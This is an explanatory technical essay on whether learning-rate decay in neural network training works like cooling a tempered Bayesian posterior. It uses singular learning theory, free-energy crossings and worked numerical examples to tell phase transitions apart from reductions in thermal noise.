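# Learning-rate decay as cooling, and temperature transitions in the Bayesian posterior

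## What do cooling and phase transition mean here?

Learning-rate decay means lowering the step size during neural network training, either suddenly or gradually. After a sudden cut, the loss often falls quickly, having barely moved for a long time. Training is noisy and smaller steps reduce the noise, so researchers have compared the cut to cooling. The comparison can be taken further, because some physical systems change in kind as they cool, as water does when it freezes. This is called a phase transition, and a branch of Bayesian statistics describes similar changes in probability distributions over network weights. The question is then whether a drop in the loss marks a phase transition or only a reduction in noise in the same network.

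### Noise in training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights w. Training looks for weights with a low loss L(w), which measures how badly the network's outputs match a set of n examples. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves the weights a short way downhill; the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the slope on all n examples is expensive, so in practice each step uses a random minibatch of B examples. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

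w ← w − η × (average gradient over the B examples)

The minibatch gradient equals the true gradient plus a random error, and the error shrinks as B grows.

That error keeps the weights from coming to rest. At the bottom of a valley in the loss, the true gradient is zero, but the random part still pushes the weights around, so they jitter by an amount that depends on η. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation that adds random noise to every gradient of a bowl-shaped loss. With a constant learning rate, the mean loss over the last 50 steps was 0.2142. Cutting the rate in stages lowered it to 0.0025. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that noise also mattered in a real network, an image classifier trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. When each gradient was computed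 on the entire data set, cutting η made almost no difference to the final training loss or test accuracy, regardless of when it was cut. When the same network was trained with minibatches, cutting η clearly helped.

Step decay was the usual schedule for image classifiers at that time. In an example from You et al., η is divided by ten every 30 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data), and performance improves sharply shortly after each cut. Language models have often used a smooth, cosine-shaped decline instead. The more recent warmup-stable-decay schedule raises η at the start, holds it constant for most of training and lowers it at the end. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that the final stage typically takes about 20% of the run and that validation perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text,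 drops steeply during it. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li et al., 2024) describes the same pattern, in which the loss stays higher than under a cosine schedule during the constant stage, then falls sharply, often ending lower than it would with cosine.

Cutting the learning rate η reduces the random jitter in the weights, which resembles cooling, but it also slows training. For a single weight at distance x from the bottom of a valley with curvature h, *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) in effect writes the update as x ← (1 − ηh)x − ηξ, where ξ is the random error. Dividing η by ten divides the variance of each random kick by a hundred. It also divides the pull back towards the bottom by ten, so the variance of the jitter falls by a factor of only about ten. Any other progress the weights make slows by the same factor as the pull. Lowering the temperature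 of a probability distribution causes no such slowdown, because a distribution has no speed.

### The posterior and its temperature

Bayesian statistics produces a probability distribution over settings of the weights, rather than one good setting. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each setting is before seeing any data, and reweights it by how well each setting fits the examples. The result is called the posterior. If L(w) is the average negative log-probability that the network with weights w assigns to n examples, the posterior is proportional to prior × exp(−nL(w)). For a single weight with L(w) = w², a flat prior and n = 100, the posterior is a bell curve centered at zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

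A tempered posterior multiplies the data term nL(w) by an inverse temperature β, which gives prior × exp(−nβL(w)). At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and as β approaches zero it widens toward the prior. In the example, β = 1/4 doubles the width of the bell curve. Setting T = 1/(nβ) turns the expression into prior × exp(−L(w)/T). Physicists write the probability of a state with energy L at temperature T in the same way. In the example, T is 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.04 at β = 1/4.

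The amount of room near the bottom of a valley matters as well as the valley's depth. The local learning coefficient λ, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced for neural networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measures that room. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum loss shrinks like ε^λ as ε approaches 0, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. For L = w², Levine (2026) calculates in *Math for AI safety* that these weights fill an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For L = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 wide, so the valley with the smaller λ has ten times as much room.

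In a model with d weights, a minimum that curves upward in every direction has λ = d/2. Neural networks rarely have such minima, because many different weight settings compute the same function. The loss is therefore flat along curves and surfaces, and λ falls below d/2. Levine's example is L = a²b², which is zero along both axes and has λ = 1/2, whereas an ordinary two-dimensional bowl has λ = 1.

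The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the posterior's total weight there, so it combines the region's loss and its volume of low-loss parameters in one number. A region with free energy 10 holds about twenty times the probability of one with free energy 13. A phase is a region around one kind of solution, with its own lowest loss and its own λ. Suppose the loss on a single parameter w has two valleys, far apart, each of which is a phase. The narrow valley has a minimum loss of 0 and rises like w² from its bottom. The broad one has a minimum loss of 0.01 and rises like w⁴. With a flat prior, the broad valley holds about 62% of the probability at T = 0.02 but only about 3% at T = 0.002. The valleys don't change with temperature, but at the lower temperature the broad valley's extra volume no longer makes up for its higher loss.

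This exchange is general in singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for degenerate models such as neural networks. To leading order, the free energy of a phase in the ordinary posterior is nL + λ log n. A phase with a higher loss can therefore hold most of the probability at small n if its λ is low enough, but a lower-loss phase replaces it as n grows. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports such a switch in a tiny network that must reconstruct six inputs from two hidden units. In its main solutions, the weight vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. The free-energy formula put the switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600, and samples from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

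That is a sample-size transition. In a temperature transition, the data stay fixed and T falls. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, varied β in three small models and saw changes of this general sort. In a network with ten hidden units, the effective number of active units fell as β rose, and its fluctuations peaked at an intermediate β. The runs are evidence that a tempered posterior can reorganise as it cools. They do not show whether a trade-off between loss and λ drives the change, because Plummer did not report λ for the competing configurations.

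All of this theory concerns Bayesian learning. Levine considers it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the link to SGD as conjectural.

### Three readings of the drop

If someone cuts η and the loss goes down, reading (a) is that fluctuations have shrunk inside one phase. The weights were already in the right valley, but the fluctuations kept them above its floor. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest version in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*. They split the loss into the height of the valley floor, which changes slowly, and a thermal loss, which is the extra height from bouncing between the walls. Cutting η reduces the thermal loss. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million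 parameters, several times with the same constant-rate stage but different final learning rates. The final validation loss was close to 3.145 + 110 × (final learning rate), except at very small rates. By that formula, ending the decay at 0.0001 instead of staying at the stable rate of 0.0006 lowers the loss by about 0.055. Wen and colleagues similarly describe a deep valley with a river along its bottom. The run moves down the river while it bounces between the walls, and the decay makes that earlier progress visible in the loss.

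Reading (b) is that the dominant phase has changed, as it can in a tempered posterior. Noise at the larger η would have kept the weights in a roomy region of low λ, and less noise would have let them move to a region with lower loss and higher λ. This can be literally true only if SGD has an effective temperature, meaning that at a fixed η its stationary distribution (its long-run distribution over weights) is close to exp(−L/T) for some T. The natural candidate for T is η/B, up to a constant.

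On reading (c), the network may change in kind without any tempered posterior that describes the change. You et al. (2019) argued for something similar. They proposed that a large η keeps the network from memorising noisy data, and that the network can learn complex patterns only after η is reduced. Either the lower noise or the shorter step could cause such a change. Even with exact gradients, plain gradient descent cannot settle in a valley whose curvature exceeds 2/η, a limit that temperature does not impose. Reducing η therefore lets it settle in narrower valleys.

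It can be hard to tell (a) from (c). In a toy language model that predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the one before it, Wen and colleagues found that the model learns the nearly certain continuations while the learning rate is constant, and improves its predictions of the uncertain ones during the decay. In their account, the decay only moves the weights down the side of the valley, even though the improved predictions would look like new learning.

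The learned solution changes in kind only under (b) and (c). If (a) is right, a network examined just before the decay already has essentially the finished solution, with some jitter. Under (b) or (c), the same examination can miss a mechanism that forms in the last fifth of training. The size of the drop does not show which of the three is right, and ordinary test data may not either. Levine points out that two mechanisms can agree on the training distribution and disagree beyond it, in which case held-out data from that distribution cannot distinguish them.

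### A distribution and a single run

Each temperature T has its own posterior distribution over all settings of the weights. A phase transition occurs when lowering T shifts the posterior's probability to a different region of weight space. This is a difference between distributions and involves no weights moving over time. A training run, however, is a single point moving through weight space, so it has to cross the region between two phases to get from one to the other. If the loss there is high, the run can stay in the first phase until training ends.

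Chen and colleagues found this difference in their polygon network, and they write that transitions of the posterior and transitions during training need not be related. The switch from pentagon to hexagon was clear in the posterior but had not appeared in their SGD runs, although it might occur with a small probability at each step. The runs did contain sudden drops in loss between other polygon solutions. These happened at a fixed learning rate of 0.005, so the loss can fall sharply without cooling. Chen and colleagues conjecture that each such drop corresponds to a posterior transition between the same two phases. Their analysis supported this for most of the drops they saw and was inconclusive for two.

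The speed of decay matters even within one valley. In the GPT-2 runs of Liu and colleagues, the lowest loss came at a final learning rate of about 0.00005, and smaller final rates did worse. They attribute this to the 1,000-step decay being too fast for the jitter to keep up. If the weights lag behind η within a valley, we can't assume they keep up between valleys, where a move may depend on a rare run of kicks in the right direction. A direct test of (b) would hold many runs at each learning rate until their distribution over phases stopped changing, before comparing rates.

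## Is lowering the temperature the same as adding data?

A posterior narrows when more examples arrive or when β rises on the same examples. The two changes look alike in the formula because n and β enter the exponent of the tempered posterior, −nβL_n(w), only as a product. Here L_n is the average loss over the n examples.

Lowering the temperature is exactly the same as adding data when the added data are copies of the original examples. Duplicating every example doubles n and leaves the average loss L_n unchanged, so the posterior is the one that β = 2 would give on the original data. Fresh examples differ from copies because they change L_n, which approaches the population loss L, the average loss over the distribution that generates the data, as n grows. Cooling therefore approximates adding fresh data to the extent that L_n is already close to L.

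### The free energy of a phase

A short calculation gives the point at which one phase replaces another. Take a region around a minimum w*, and split the loss at each point into L_n(w*) and the height ε above it. The posterior's total weight in the region is then exp(−nβL_n(w*)) times the sum of exp(−nβε) over the region, with each point counted in proportion to the prior. By the definition of λ, the volume of weights with height below ε is about aε^λ for some constant a. The sum is therefore

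∫ exp(−nβε) × aλε^(λ−1) dε = aΓ(λ+1) × (nβ)^(−λ)

where Γ(λ+1) is a number that depends only on λ. Minus the logarithm of the total weight is the free energy:

F ≈ nβL_n(w*) + λ log(nβ) + c

The constant c contains the terms that do not grow with nβ, including the effect of the prior. If a valley's volume has an extra logarithmic factor, there is also a smaller term proportional to log log(nβ).

The factor exp(−nβε) is close to 1 for heights ε well below T = 1/(nβ) and close to 0 for heights well above it. So the posterior weight of a phase roughly measures the volume within T of the valley floor, and λ sets how fast that volume shrinks as T falls.

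Now let phase A have the higher loss and the smaller λ, and phase B the lower loss and the larger λ. Their free energies are equal when

nβΔL = Δλ log(nβ) + Δc

Here ΔL is A's loss minus B's, while Δλ and Δc are B's values minus A's. As nβ increases, the left side grows in proportion to it and the right side only logarithmically, so B comes to hold most of the probability. For the narrow and broad valleys of the previous section, ΔL = 0.01, Δλ = 1/4 and Δc is about 0.02, so the two sides are equal at nβ ≈ 122, or T ≈ 0.008. An ordinary posterior (β = 1) on 122 examples has this value of nβ, and so does a posterior on 1,220 examples at β = 0.1, so both are at the crossover if L_n is the same in both cases.

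The accuracy of the λ term at realistic sizes is disputed. *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a LessWrong essay on singular learning theory (SLT), argues that even in a clean singular model, the theory's limit applies only to astronomically large data sets, roughly exponential in the size of the model. If that is right, a calculated crossing may be far from the real one. The objection doesn't affect the link between n and β, though, because the exact integral depends only on their product. Cooling and adding data would still reach the crossing at the same value of nβ, even if that value differs from the calculated one.

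### From pentagon to hexagon

For example, the polygon network of Chen and colleagues has 18 parameters: a two-number weight vector and a bias for each of its six inputs. Rotating the hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss rises in only the other 17 directions. Each contributes 1/2 to λ, for a total of 8.5. The pentagon leaves out one input, so that input's weight vector and bias can vary within limits without affecting the loss. These three additional flat directions lower λ to 7.

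For the constant c, Chen and colleagues kept only the contribution of the prior, a standard normal distribution that makes large weights less probable. It comes to 6.38 for the hexagon and at least 3.62 for the pentagon. The two losses differ by 0.02055, so the crossing condition at β = 1 reads

0.02055 × n = 1.5 × log n + 2.75

and its solution is n = 601. Without the constant the answer would be about 445, so the constant matters a good deal at this size even though it drops out of the theory as n goes to infinity.

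To check the prediction, they drew ten data sets for each n and sampled the posterior with Markov chains, which are random walks that visit each region of weight space in proportion to its probability. They then classified each sample by the number of corners of its polygon and the number of positive biases. The sampled range of 600 to 700 comes from this classification. Below about n = 400 the classification became uncertain, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from those results.

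The agreement between 601 and the sampled range is less secure than it looks. Chen and colleagues define an example's probability as proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), but the losses they tabulate are squared errors without the ½. Including it halves ΔL and moves the predicted switch to about n = 1,317, roughly twice the sampled value. Either the sampler also omitted the ½, or the neglected parts of the constant happen to account for the difference.

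If only nβ matters, the sampled range can be converted into a temperature range. With the data fixed at n = 1,000, the hexagon should replace the pentagon as β rises from 0.6 to 0.7, or equivalently as T falls from about 0.0017 to 0.0014. This is an inference, because the samples that showed the switch all came from the ordinary posterior, at β = 1.

On a single data set, the switch could easily fall outside that range. Chen and colleagues list the weights of both polygons, so the loss of each on any example can be calculated. For a pentagon that ignores a given input, the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across examples. Over 1,000 examples, ΔL is therefore 0.021 with a standard error of 0.005. The calculated switch would move to β ≈ 0.46 if ΔL were one standard error larger, and to β ≈ 0.85 if it were one standard error smaller. The published range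 hides this spread because it averages over ten data sets. A cooling experiment on this network would also need several data sets.

Some crossings would not show up in such an experiment. The network has another pentagon solution, with a positive bias on the ignored input, a loss of 0.06180 and λ = 8.5. By the same formula, its free energy drops below that of the ordinary pentagon near n = 1,600. By then the hexagon holds nearly all the posterior probability, so the crossing between the two pentagons has no visible effect.

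### Sample size as an inverse temperature

LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, leave β out and treat the number of data points, n, as the inverse temperature. At small n, many settings of the weights are consistent with the data, just as many states are accessible to a hot physical system. At large n, only settings close to the best one remain probable.

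They then carry over the standard quantities of thermodynamics. Let Z be the integral of the unnormalized posterior over weight space. In physics, the average energy is the rate at which −log Z grows with the inverse temperature. In the Bayesian case, adding one example to the first n increases −log Z by exactly the loss from predicting that example using the first n. The counterpart of energy is therefore the loss on unseen data, which is about L + λ/n when n is large.

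Heat capacity is the rate at which energy rises with temperature. With T = 1/n, the energy is L + λT, so the heat capacity is λ. LaMont and Wiggins call it the learning capacity. For a regular model with d parameters, it equals d/2. They point out that this is the equipartition theorem of classical physics, under which each degree of freedom of a gas contributes 1/2 to its heat capacity.

One example is a mixture of two chemical species that decay at different rates. The model has three free parameters: the two rates and the share of one species. With 100 observations and both species equally common, the calculated capacity was 1.5, the same as for a regular model with three parameters. With one species absent, it was 0.61, because the decay rate of an absent species has no effect on the data.

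The capacity can also vary with n inside a single valley. LaMont and Wiggins show this for a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a prior worth n₀ observations, where the capacity per parameter is 1/2 divided by (1 + n₀/n)². At n = n₀ it is 1/8 instead of 1/2. The prior still strongly affects the posterior at that sample size, so the formula with a constant λ doesn't yet apply.

In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) estimated the quantity for neural networks. They trained about 100 networks at each of roughly 14 sample sizes, from 200 to 50,000, and computed the capacity from how the test loss fell as n grew. A convolutional image classifier with 262,238 weights had a capacity of about 4,600 at the largest n, compared with 131,000 for a regular model of that size. Some of the estimates are very rough. For a handwritten-digit network with 43,746 weights, the estimate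 was 231 with an uncertainty of 204.

In most of these networks, the capacity was flat at small n, rose, and then flattened again. The rise could come from a succession of phases with growing λ, or from a single phase in which the data gradually outweigh the prior, as in the normal distribution above. The measured curves don't show which explanation is right. The networks were also trained with SGD rather than sampled from the posterior. When the same team used a sampler, the capacity estimates were much larger, although most of the broad pattern remained.

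Chen, Chang and Chaudhari's measurements start from the idea that n acts as an inverse temperature, but they call this identification "just a pattern matching exercise". The n appears in the exponent only because L_n is an average. If the ordinary posterior is written with the sum of the losses, the exponent has no separate factor of n. They also describe analogies based on β and on the learning rate divided by the batch size, and say such analogies can be unrelated to each other. Applying a result about one "temperature" to another therefore requires an argument.

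LaMont and Wiggins also considered varying β, but decided against it. The posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior at every n, but only when β = 1. Varying β instead of n also makes the average energy the mean loss on the training examples, so it no longer measures prediction of new ones. They grant that β has practical advantages, because it varies continuously and raising it leads smoothly from the Bayesian posterior to the single best fit.

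Despite these objections, raising β is a better comparison for learning-rate decay than adding data, because neither raising β nor cutting η changes the training data.

### What cooling leaves in place

The difference between the two operations is easy to see in a model with one parameter. Suppose we estimate the mean of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 from n = 100 draws, using a flat prior. The tempered posterior is also a bell curve, centred on the average of the draws, with standard deviation 1/√(nβ). That average typically misses the true mean by 0.1.

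Raising β to 100 narrows the posterior from a width of 0.1 to 0.01, but its centre stays 0.1 away from the truth. With 10,000 data points at β = 1, the posterior is just as narrow, because nβ = 10,000 in both cases, but its centre is typically only 0.01 away. The population loss of a random draw from the posterior exceeds the lowest possible value by 1/(2n) + 1/(2nβ) on average. Cooling shrinks only the second term, so it reduces this excess from 0.01 to about 0.005, while the larger data set reduces it to 0.0001.

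With more than one phase, cooling can cause a switch that extra data would never cause. LaMont and Wiggins use the standard result that fitting K parameters to n examples lowers the training loss, on average, by K/(2n) below that of the true distribution. This is overfitting, and the loss on new data rises by the same amount. Suppose that two regular phases can both express the true distribution exactly, and that one has 20 extra parameters which can fit only noise. With 1,000 examples, the larger phase has a training loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 10. Leaving constants aside, the crossing condition is

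0.01 × nβ = 10 × log(nβ)

and it holds at nβ ≈ 9,100. At fixed n = 1,000 the posterior therefore moves into the overfitted phase when β passes about 9. If n grows instead, with β = 1, the gap in training loss shrinks as 10/n. Its contribution to the free energy stays at 10, while the cost of the extra parameters is 10 log n and keeps rising. The smaller phase holds most of the probability at every realistic n.

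As β goes to infinity, the posterior concentrates on the minimisers of L_n, which may fit noise in the sample, whereas as n goes to infinity it concentrates on the minimisers of L. This difference matters more for training when the network sees the same examples many times. If each example appears only once, the minibatch gradients estimate the gradient of L, and there is no fixed sample to overfit.

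### High and low temperatures

The physicists Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) worked out a version of this in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, for small networks whose weights follow a tempered distribution. Their temperature, 1/β, stays the same when examples are added. In their high-temperature limit, β goes to zero and the number of examples per weight, α, goes to infinity, while the product αβ stays fixed.

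Each example then has hardly any influence on the weights. It takes a very large number of examples to have an effect, and with that many, L_n has already converged to L. Only the ratio of the number of examples to the temperature matters. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (2019), which uses the same limit for networks with a hidden layer, notes that this ratio can be read equally well as an effective temperature or as a scaled training-set size.

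A perceptron makes the limit concrete. It is a network with a single layer that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Let every weight be +1 or −1, and let a "student" perceptron learn from examples that a "teacher" perceptron has labelled. The overlap R is 1 when all their weights agree and 0 when half of them do. *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks* gives the free energy per weight, which for labels without noise is

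αβ × arccos(R)/π − S(R)

Student and teacher disagree on a fraction arccos(R)/π of inputs. The entropy S(R) measures how many students have overlap R. It is largest at R = 0 and falls to zero at R = 1, where only the teacher's own weights remain. At small αβ, the free energy is lowest for students that partly match the teacher. At αβ ≈ 1.7, the minimum jumps from R ≈ 0.58 to R = 1, and the error drops from about 30% to zero.

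This is a phase transition in which n and β are interchangeable. It occurs with 170 examples per weight at β = 0.01, or with 1,700 at β = 0.001. *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks* finds that fairly small amounts of noise replace the jump with gradual improvement.

Seung and colleagues found that the high-temperature theory remained a very good approximation at lower temperatures for the single-layer networks they solved in full, provided the network could represent the target rule exactly. When it could not, the theory generally gave the wrong shape for the curve of error against number of examples. In these cases, cooling could increase the error on new data. The distribution could also break up into many equally good minima separated by high barriers, which physicists call a spin glass. Seung and colleagues attribute these effects to the random choice of training examples,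 which the high-temperature limit averages away.

The polygon network is one of the harder cases because even its hexagon solution cannot reconstruct the inputs exactly. The conversion to β = 0.6 to 0.7 assumes that sampling noise does not dominate. This assumption is plausible for β below 1, apart from the spread between data sets, but much less plausible for β far above 1.

Work outside the high-temperature limit tends to treat data and temperature as separate controls. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) describes deep learning with two parameters, the amount of data relative to the size of the model and the temperature, and notes that both are easy to adjust in training. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) includes a phase diagram for Hopfield networks, an older kind of network that stores patterns, with the amount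 of data on one axis and temperature on the other. A student network tries to learn a teacher's pattern from examples the teacher generates, and it learns nothing about the pattern when the temperature is too high and the data set too small. The teacher generates its examples at the same temperature at which the student learns, so lowering the temperature also makes the data cleaner. The diagram therefore can't be used to predict how cooling would affect a student whose data stay the same.

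## What would a temperature transition look like in the loss?

The expected loss of a posterior is the average loss of weights drawn from it. It falls as T falls, even if the posterior stays in one phase. To recognise a transition, we need to know how fast the loss falls without one.

### Cooling inside one phase

Take a phase whose lowest loss is L*. The free-energy integral in the previous section already contains the weight of each height ε above L*, so the height of a random draw has a density proportional to

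ε^(λ−1) × exp(−ε/T)

This is a gamma distribution with mean λT and variance λT², which makes the expected loss

L* + λT

The expected loss L* + λT is a straight line in T, with slope λ and value L* at T = 0. A phase with L* = 0.10 and λ = 5 has an expected loss of 0.105 at 1/T = 1,000 and 0.1005 at 1/T = 10,000. The solution is the same at both temperatures, and only the thermal loss λT has shrunk. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula of the same form to their GPT-2 runs, with the final learning rate in place of T.

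The line is exact only at low temperature. An extra logarithmic factor in the volume lowers the mean height by about T/log(1/T), which bends it slightly. The prior bends it more, as it did in LaMont and Wiggins's normal distribution. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use a formula for a bowl-shaped valley that includes this effect. If the valley has curvature h in some direction and the prior is a bell curve of width r, that direction adds

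½ × T × r²h / (T + r²h)

to the expected loss. When T is far above r²h, the prior alone limits the weight, and the contribution stays near r²h/2 however much T changes. When T is far below r²h, the contribution is T/2. As the posterior cools, more and more directions pass from the first regime to the second, so the slope rises gradually within a single valley. A rising slope is therefore weak evidence of a transition unless the rise is abrupt.

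### Crossing into another phase

Suppose phase A has L* = 0.10 and λ = 5, phase B has L* = 0.08 and λ = 15, and their constants c are equal. By the crossing condition of the previous section, their free energies are equal when

0.02/T = 10 × log(1/T)

which gives 1/T ≈ 4,170, or T ≈ 0.00024. At that temperature A's line is at 0.1012 and B's is at 0.0836, so the expected loss jumps down by about 0.018. The jump is a little smaller than the gap of 0.02 between the two floors because B has more thermal loss.

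The posterior switches from A to B over a small range of temperatures. Near the crossing, the log-odds of B against A rise by 0.0176 for each unit of 1/T, so B's probability goes from 10% to 90% as 1/T rises from about 4,040 to 4,290, a 6% drop in temperature. If the posterior stayed in A, the same drop would lower the loss by only about 0.00007.

On either side of the switch, the loss is linear in T, with slope 5 before it and slope 15 after it. Extending the two lines to T = 0 gives 0.10 and 0.08, the floors of the two phases. After the switch, further cooling lowers the loss only a little. Going from 1/T = 5,000 to 50,000 inside B lowers it by 15 × (0.0002 − 0.00002) = 0.0027. A tenfold cooling at higher temperatures has a much larger effect. Going from 1/T = 400 to 4,000 inside A lowers the loss by 0.011, more than half the size of the jump. To tell a jump from a drop in thermal loss,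 we have to look at how narrow a temperature range the fall occupies, as well as how large it is.

The loss also varies more during a switch, because some draws come from A and others from B, and the gap between the two levels adds to the variance. The heat capacity equals the variance of the loss divided by T², and within one phase it is λ. It rises from 5 to a peak of about 1,360, then falls to 15. The standard deviation of the loss among draws rises from about 0.0005 in A just before the switch to about 0.009 midway through it.

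Plummer gives a more general identity. As β rises, the expected value of any quantity f changes at a rate equal to the covariance of f with the log-likelihood, so the rate cannot exceed the product of their two standard deviations. If f is 1 for draws that use a particular mechanism and 0 for all others, its standard deviation is at most 1/2. At equilibrium, the mechanism can therefore appear over a narrow range of β only if the loss fluctuates strongly there.

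### How small gaps blur the jump

The jump is harder to see when the phases are more alike. The table shows the same calculation with a loss gap ten times smaller, first with the same two values of λ and then with values that differ by only 1.

| Gap between floors | λ of A and B | Switch at 1/T | Jump in expected loss | Range of 1/T from 10% to 90% | Peak heat capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
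| 0.02 | 5 and 15 | 4,170 | 0.0176 | 250 (6%) | 1,360 |
| 0.002 | 5 and 15 | 54,500 | 0.0018 | 2,400 (4%) | 2,460 |
| 0.002 | 5 and 6 | 4,170 | 0.0018 | 2,500 (60%) | 20 |

With the same two values of λ, the smaller gap moves the switch to a temperature about 13 times lower and makes the jump ten times smaller. The switch spans a wider range of 1/T, but it is still narrow relative to the temperature. A precise enough measurement would show a sharp step.

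The last row no longer shows a step. B's probability rises from 10% at 1/T ≈ 2,900 to 90% at about 5,400, as T almost halves. The expected loss falls by 0.0023 over this range, compared with 0.0008 for a posterior that stays in A. On a plot, this would look like a bend in the line, much like the bend the prior can cause in a single valley.

The sharpness depends on the ratio of the jump to T, which at the crossing equals Δλ × (log(1/T) − 1), where Δλ is the difference between the two values of λ. This ratio is 73, 99 and 7 in the three rows. The transition is barely detectable between phases that differ by one or two constrained directions, but it would be very sharp between phases of a large network whose λ differ by hundreds. A true discontinuity would require an infinite ratio, so every switch in a finite model is a steep but smooth curve.

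### How a sampler can miss a switch

Sharp switches are the hardest to sample. In the original example, B has about two billionths of the probability at 1/T = 3,000, and A has less than a millionth at 1/T = 5,000. Chains run at these two temperatures would almost never visit the same phase. This is a problem for methods that cool in steps or exchange states between neighbouring temperatures, which depend on overlap between one temperature and the next.

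Spacing the temperatures more closely helps. *Refined Gradient-Based Temperature Optimization for the Replica-Exchange Monte-Carlo Method* (2026) automatically adjusts the temperatures of an exchange method, using spin systems, which are simple models of magnets. The temperatures end up clustered where the heat capacity is largest. If a sweep of the example jumped from 1/T = 1,000 to 10,000, it would measure heat capacities of 5 and 15 and miss the peak. The switch would still show in the expected loss, which would fall from 0.105 to 0.0815, far below the 0.1005 expected from A's line.

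That is true only if the chains reach B. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, points out that the region that matters below an abrupt transition can hold a vanishingly small fraction of the prior. If chains are cooled from a high temperature, there may be none in that region when it starts to dominate the posterior. They would then follow A's line down to 0.10, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point, and the measured loss would show no jump even though the posterior has one. Yallup's alternative to cooling is to lower a ceiling on the loss, softened so that gradients can guide the samples beneath it. In synthetic models with abrupt transitions, this method produced posterior samples where tempering failed.

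A smooth curve from a cooling sweep is therefore informative only if there is evidence that the chains reached equilibrium. One check is to start some chains hot and others cold. If the two groups give different results at the same temperature, at least one has not reached equilibrium.

### Temperature sweeps in small models

Some exactly solvable posteriors have sharp transitions. *Replica Theory of Spherical Boltzmann Machine Ensembles* (2026) predicts a cascade of them in a simple Boltzmann machine, a network that learns a probability distribution over patterns. These transitions occur as another parameter of the model decreases at fixed temperature, so cooling does not cause them.

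Sweeps that do lower the temperature have found gradual changes. Plummer sampled three singular models at values of β spanning several orders of magnitude, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a type of Markov chain that uses gradients to make long moves. The models were the small network described earlier, a mixture of two bell curves with means μ and −μ, and a reduced-rank regression, whose matrix of coefficients is a product of two thinner matrices. Plummer tracked the size of μ in the mixture and the matrix's second singular value in the regression. The second singular value, which is zero if the matrix has rank one, shrank towards zero as β rose. All the tracked quantities changed smoothly, while β times their variance peaked at an intermediate β. Smooth curves with a peak in fluctuations amount to a gradual crossover, though Plummer calls this "phase-transition-like behavior".

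The peaks are also weaker evidence than a peak in heat capacity would be, because a single valley can produce them. For one weight w with a Gaussian prior and a quadratic loss centred at zero, the variance of w² is nearly constant at small β and falls as 1/β² at large β, so β times the variance rises and then falls even though there is only one phase. Plummer did not report the variance of the total loss, which would have been a more direct test.

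Another reason for doubt is that the network used fewer hidden units as it cooled. In the two-phase calculation, the trade-off between loss and λ makes cooling favour the phase with the larger λ. If fewer active units mean a smaller λ, the network changed in the opposite direction. A simpler explanation is that the prior spreads weight over many units, and the data gradually override it.

With a symmetric prior, the mixture's two mirror-image solutions have equal posterior probability at every temperature. Plummer describes the posterior as concentrating on one of them as β rises, but chains that stay in one solution have only failed to cross to the other.

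A second sweep, in Plummer's (2026) *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, covered a narrower range. It used seven values of β from 0.25 to 2 and 200 examples, so 1/T ran from 50 to 400. The models were again a mixture of two bell curves and a reduced-rank regression, this time with a true rank of two. A measure of how much the log-likelihood fluctuates fell smoothly as β rose. Plummer concludes that the posterior stiffened continuously and that the measure was not detecting a phase transition.

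However, this measure differs from the heat capacity because the paper treats the sum of the variances of the individual log-likelihoods as equal to the variance of their total, which ignores correlations between examples. In a regular model with d parameters at β = 1, the sum is about d and the variance of the total is about d/2. A large jump between phases would probably have disturbed either quantity, so the smooth curves are still evidence against a switch in this temperature range, though not outside it.

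### A straight line, then frozen chains

In *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) swept a wider range of temperatures in a network with 1,000 trainable weights and 50 hidden units. The network had to memorise random labels for 1,800 examples, close to the most that plain gradient descent could fit. The energy in their posterior is the total loss plus a small penalty on large weights, so dividing their temperatures by 1,800 converts them to the T used here.

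From T = 0.1 down to about 0.0001, the average energy was almost proportional to temperature, with a fitted exponent of 0.989 ± 0.019. This matches L* + λT with a negligible L* and a constant λ, so there is no sign of a switch over this roughly thousandfold range. Zambon and colleagues consider the near-linear relation typical of a glassy phase, in which the number of accessible states is limited, but a single valley with a fixed λ would produce the same relation.

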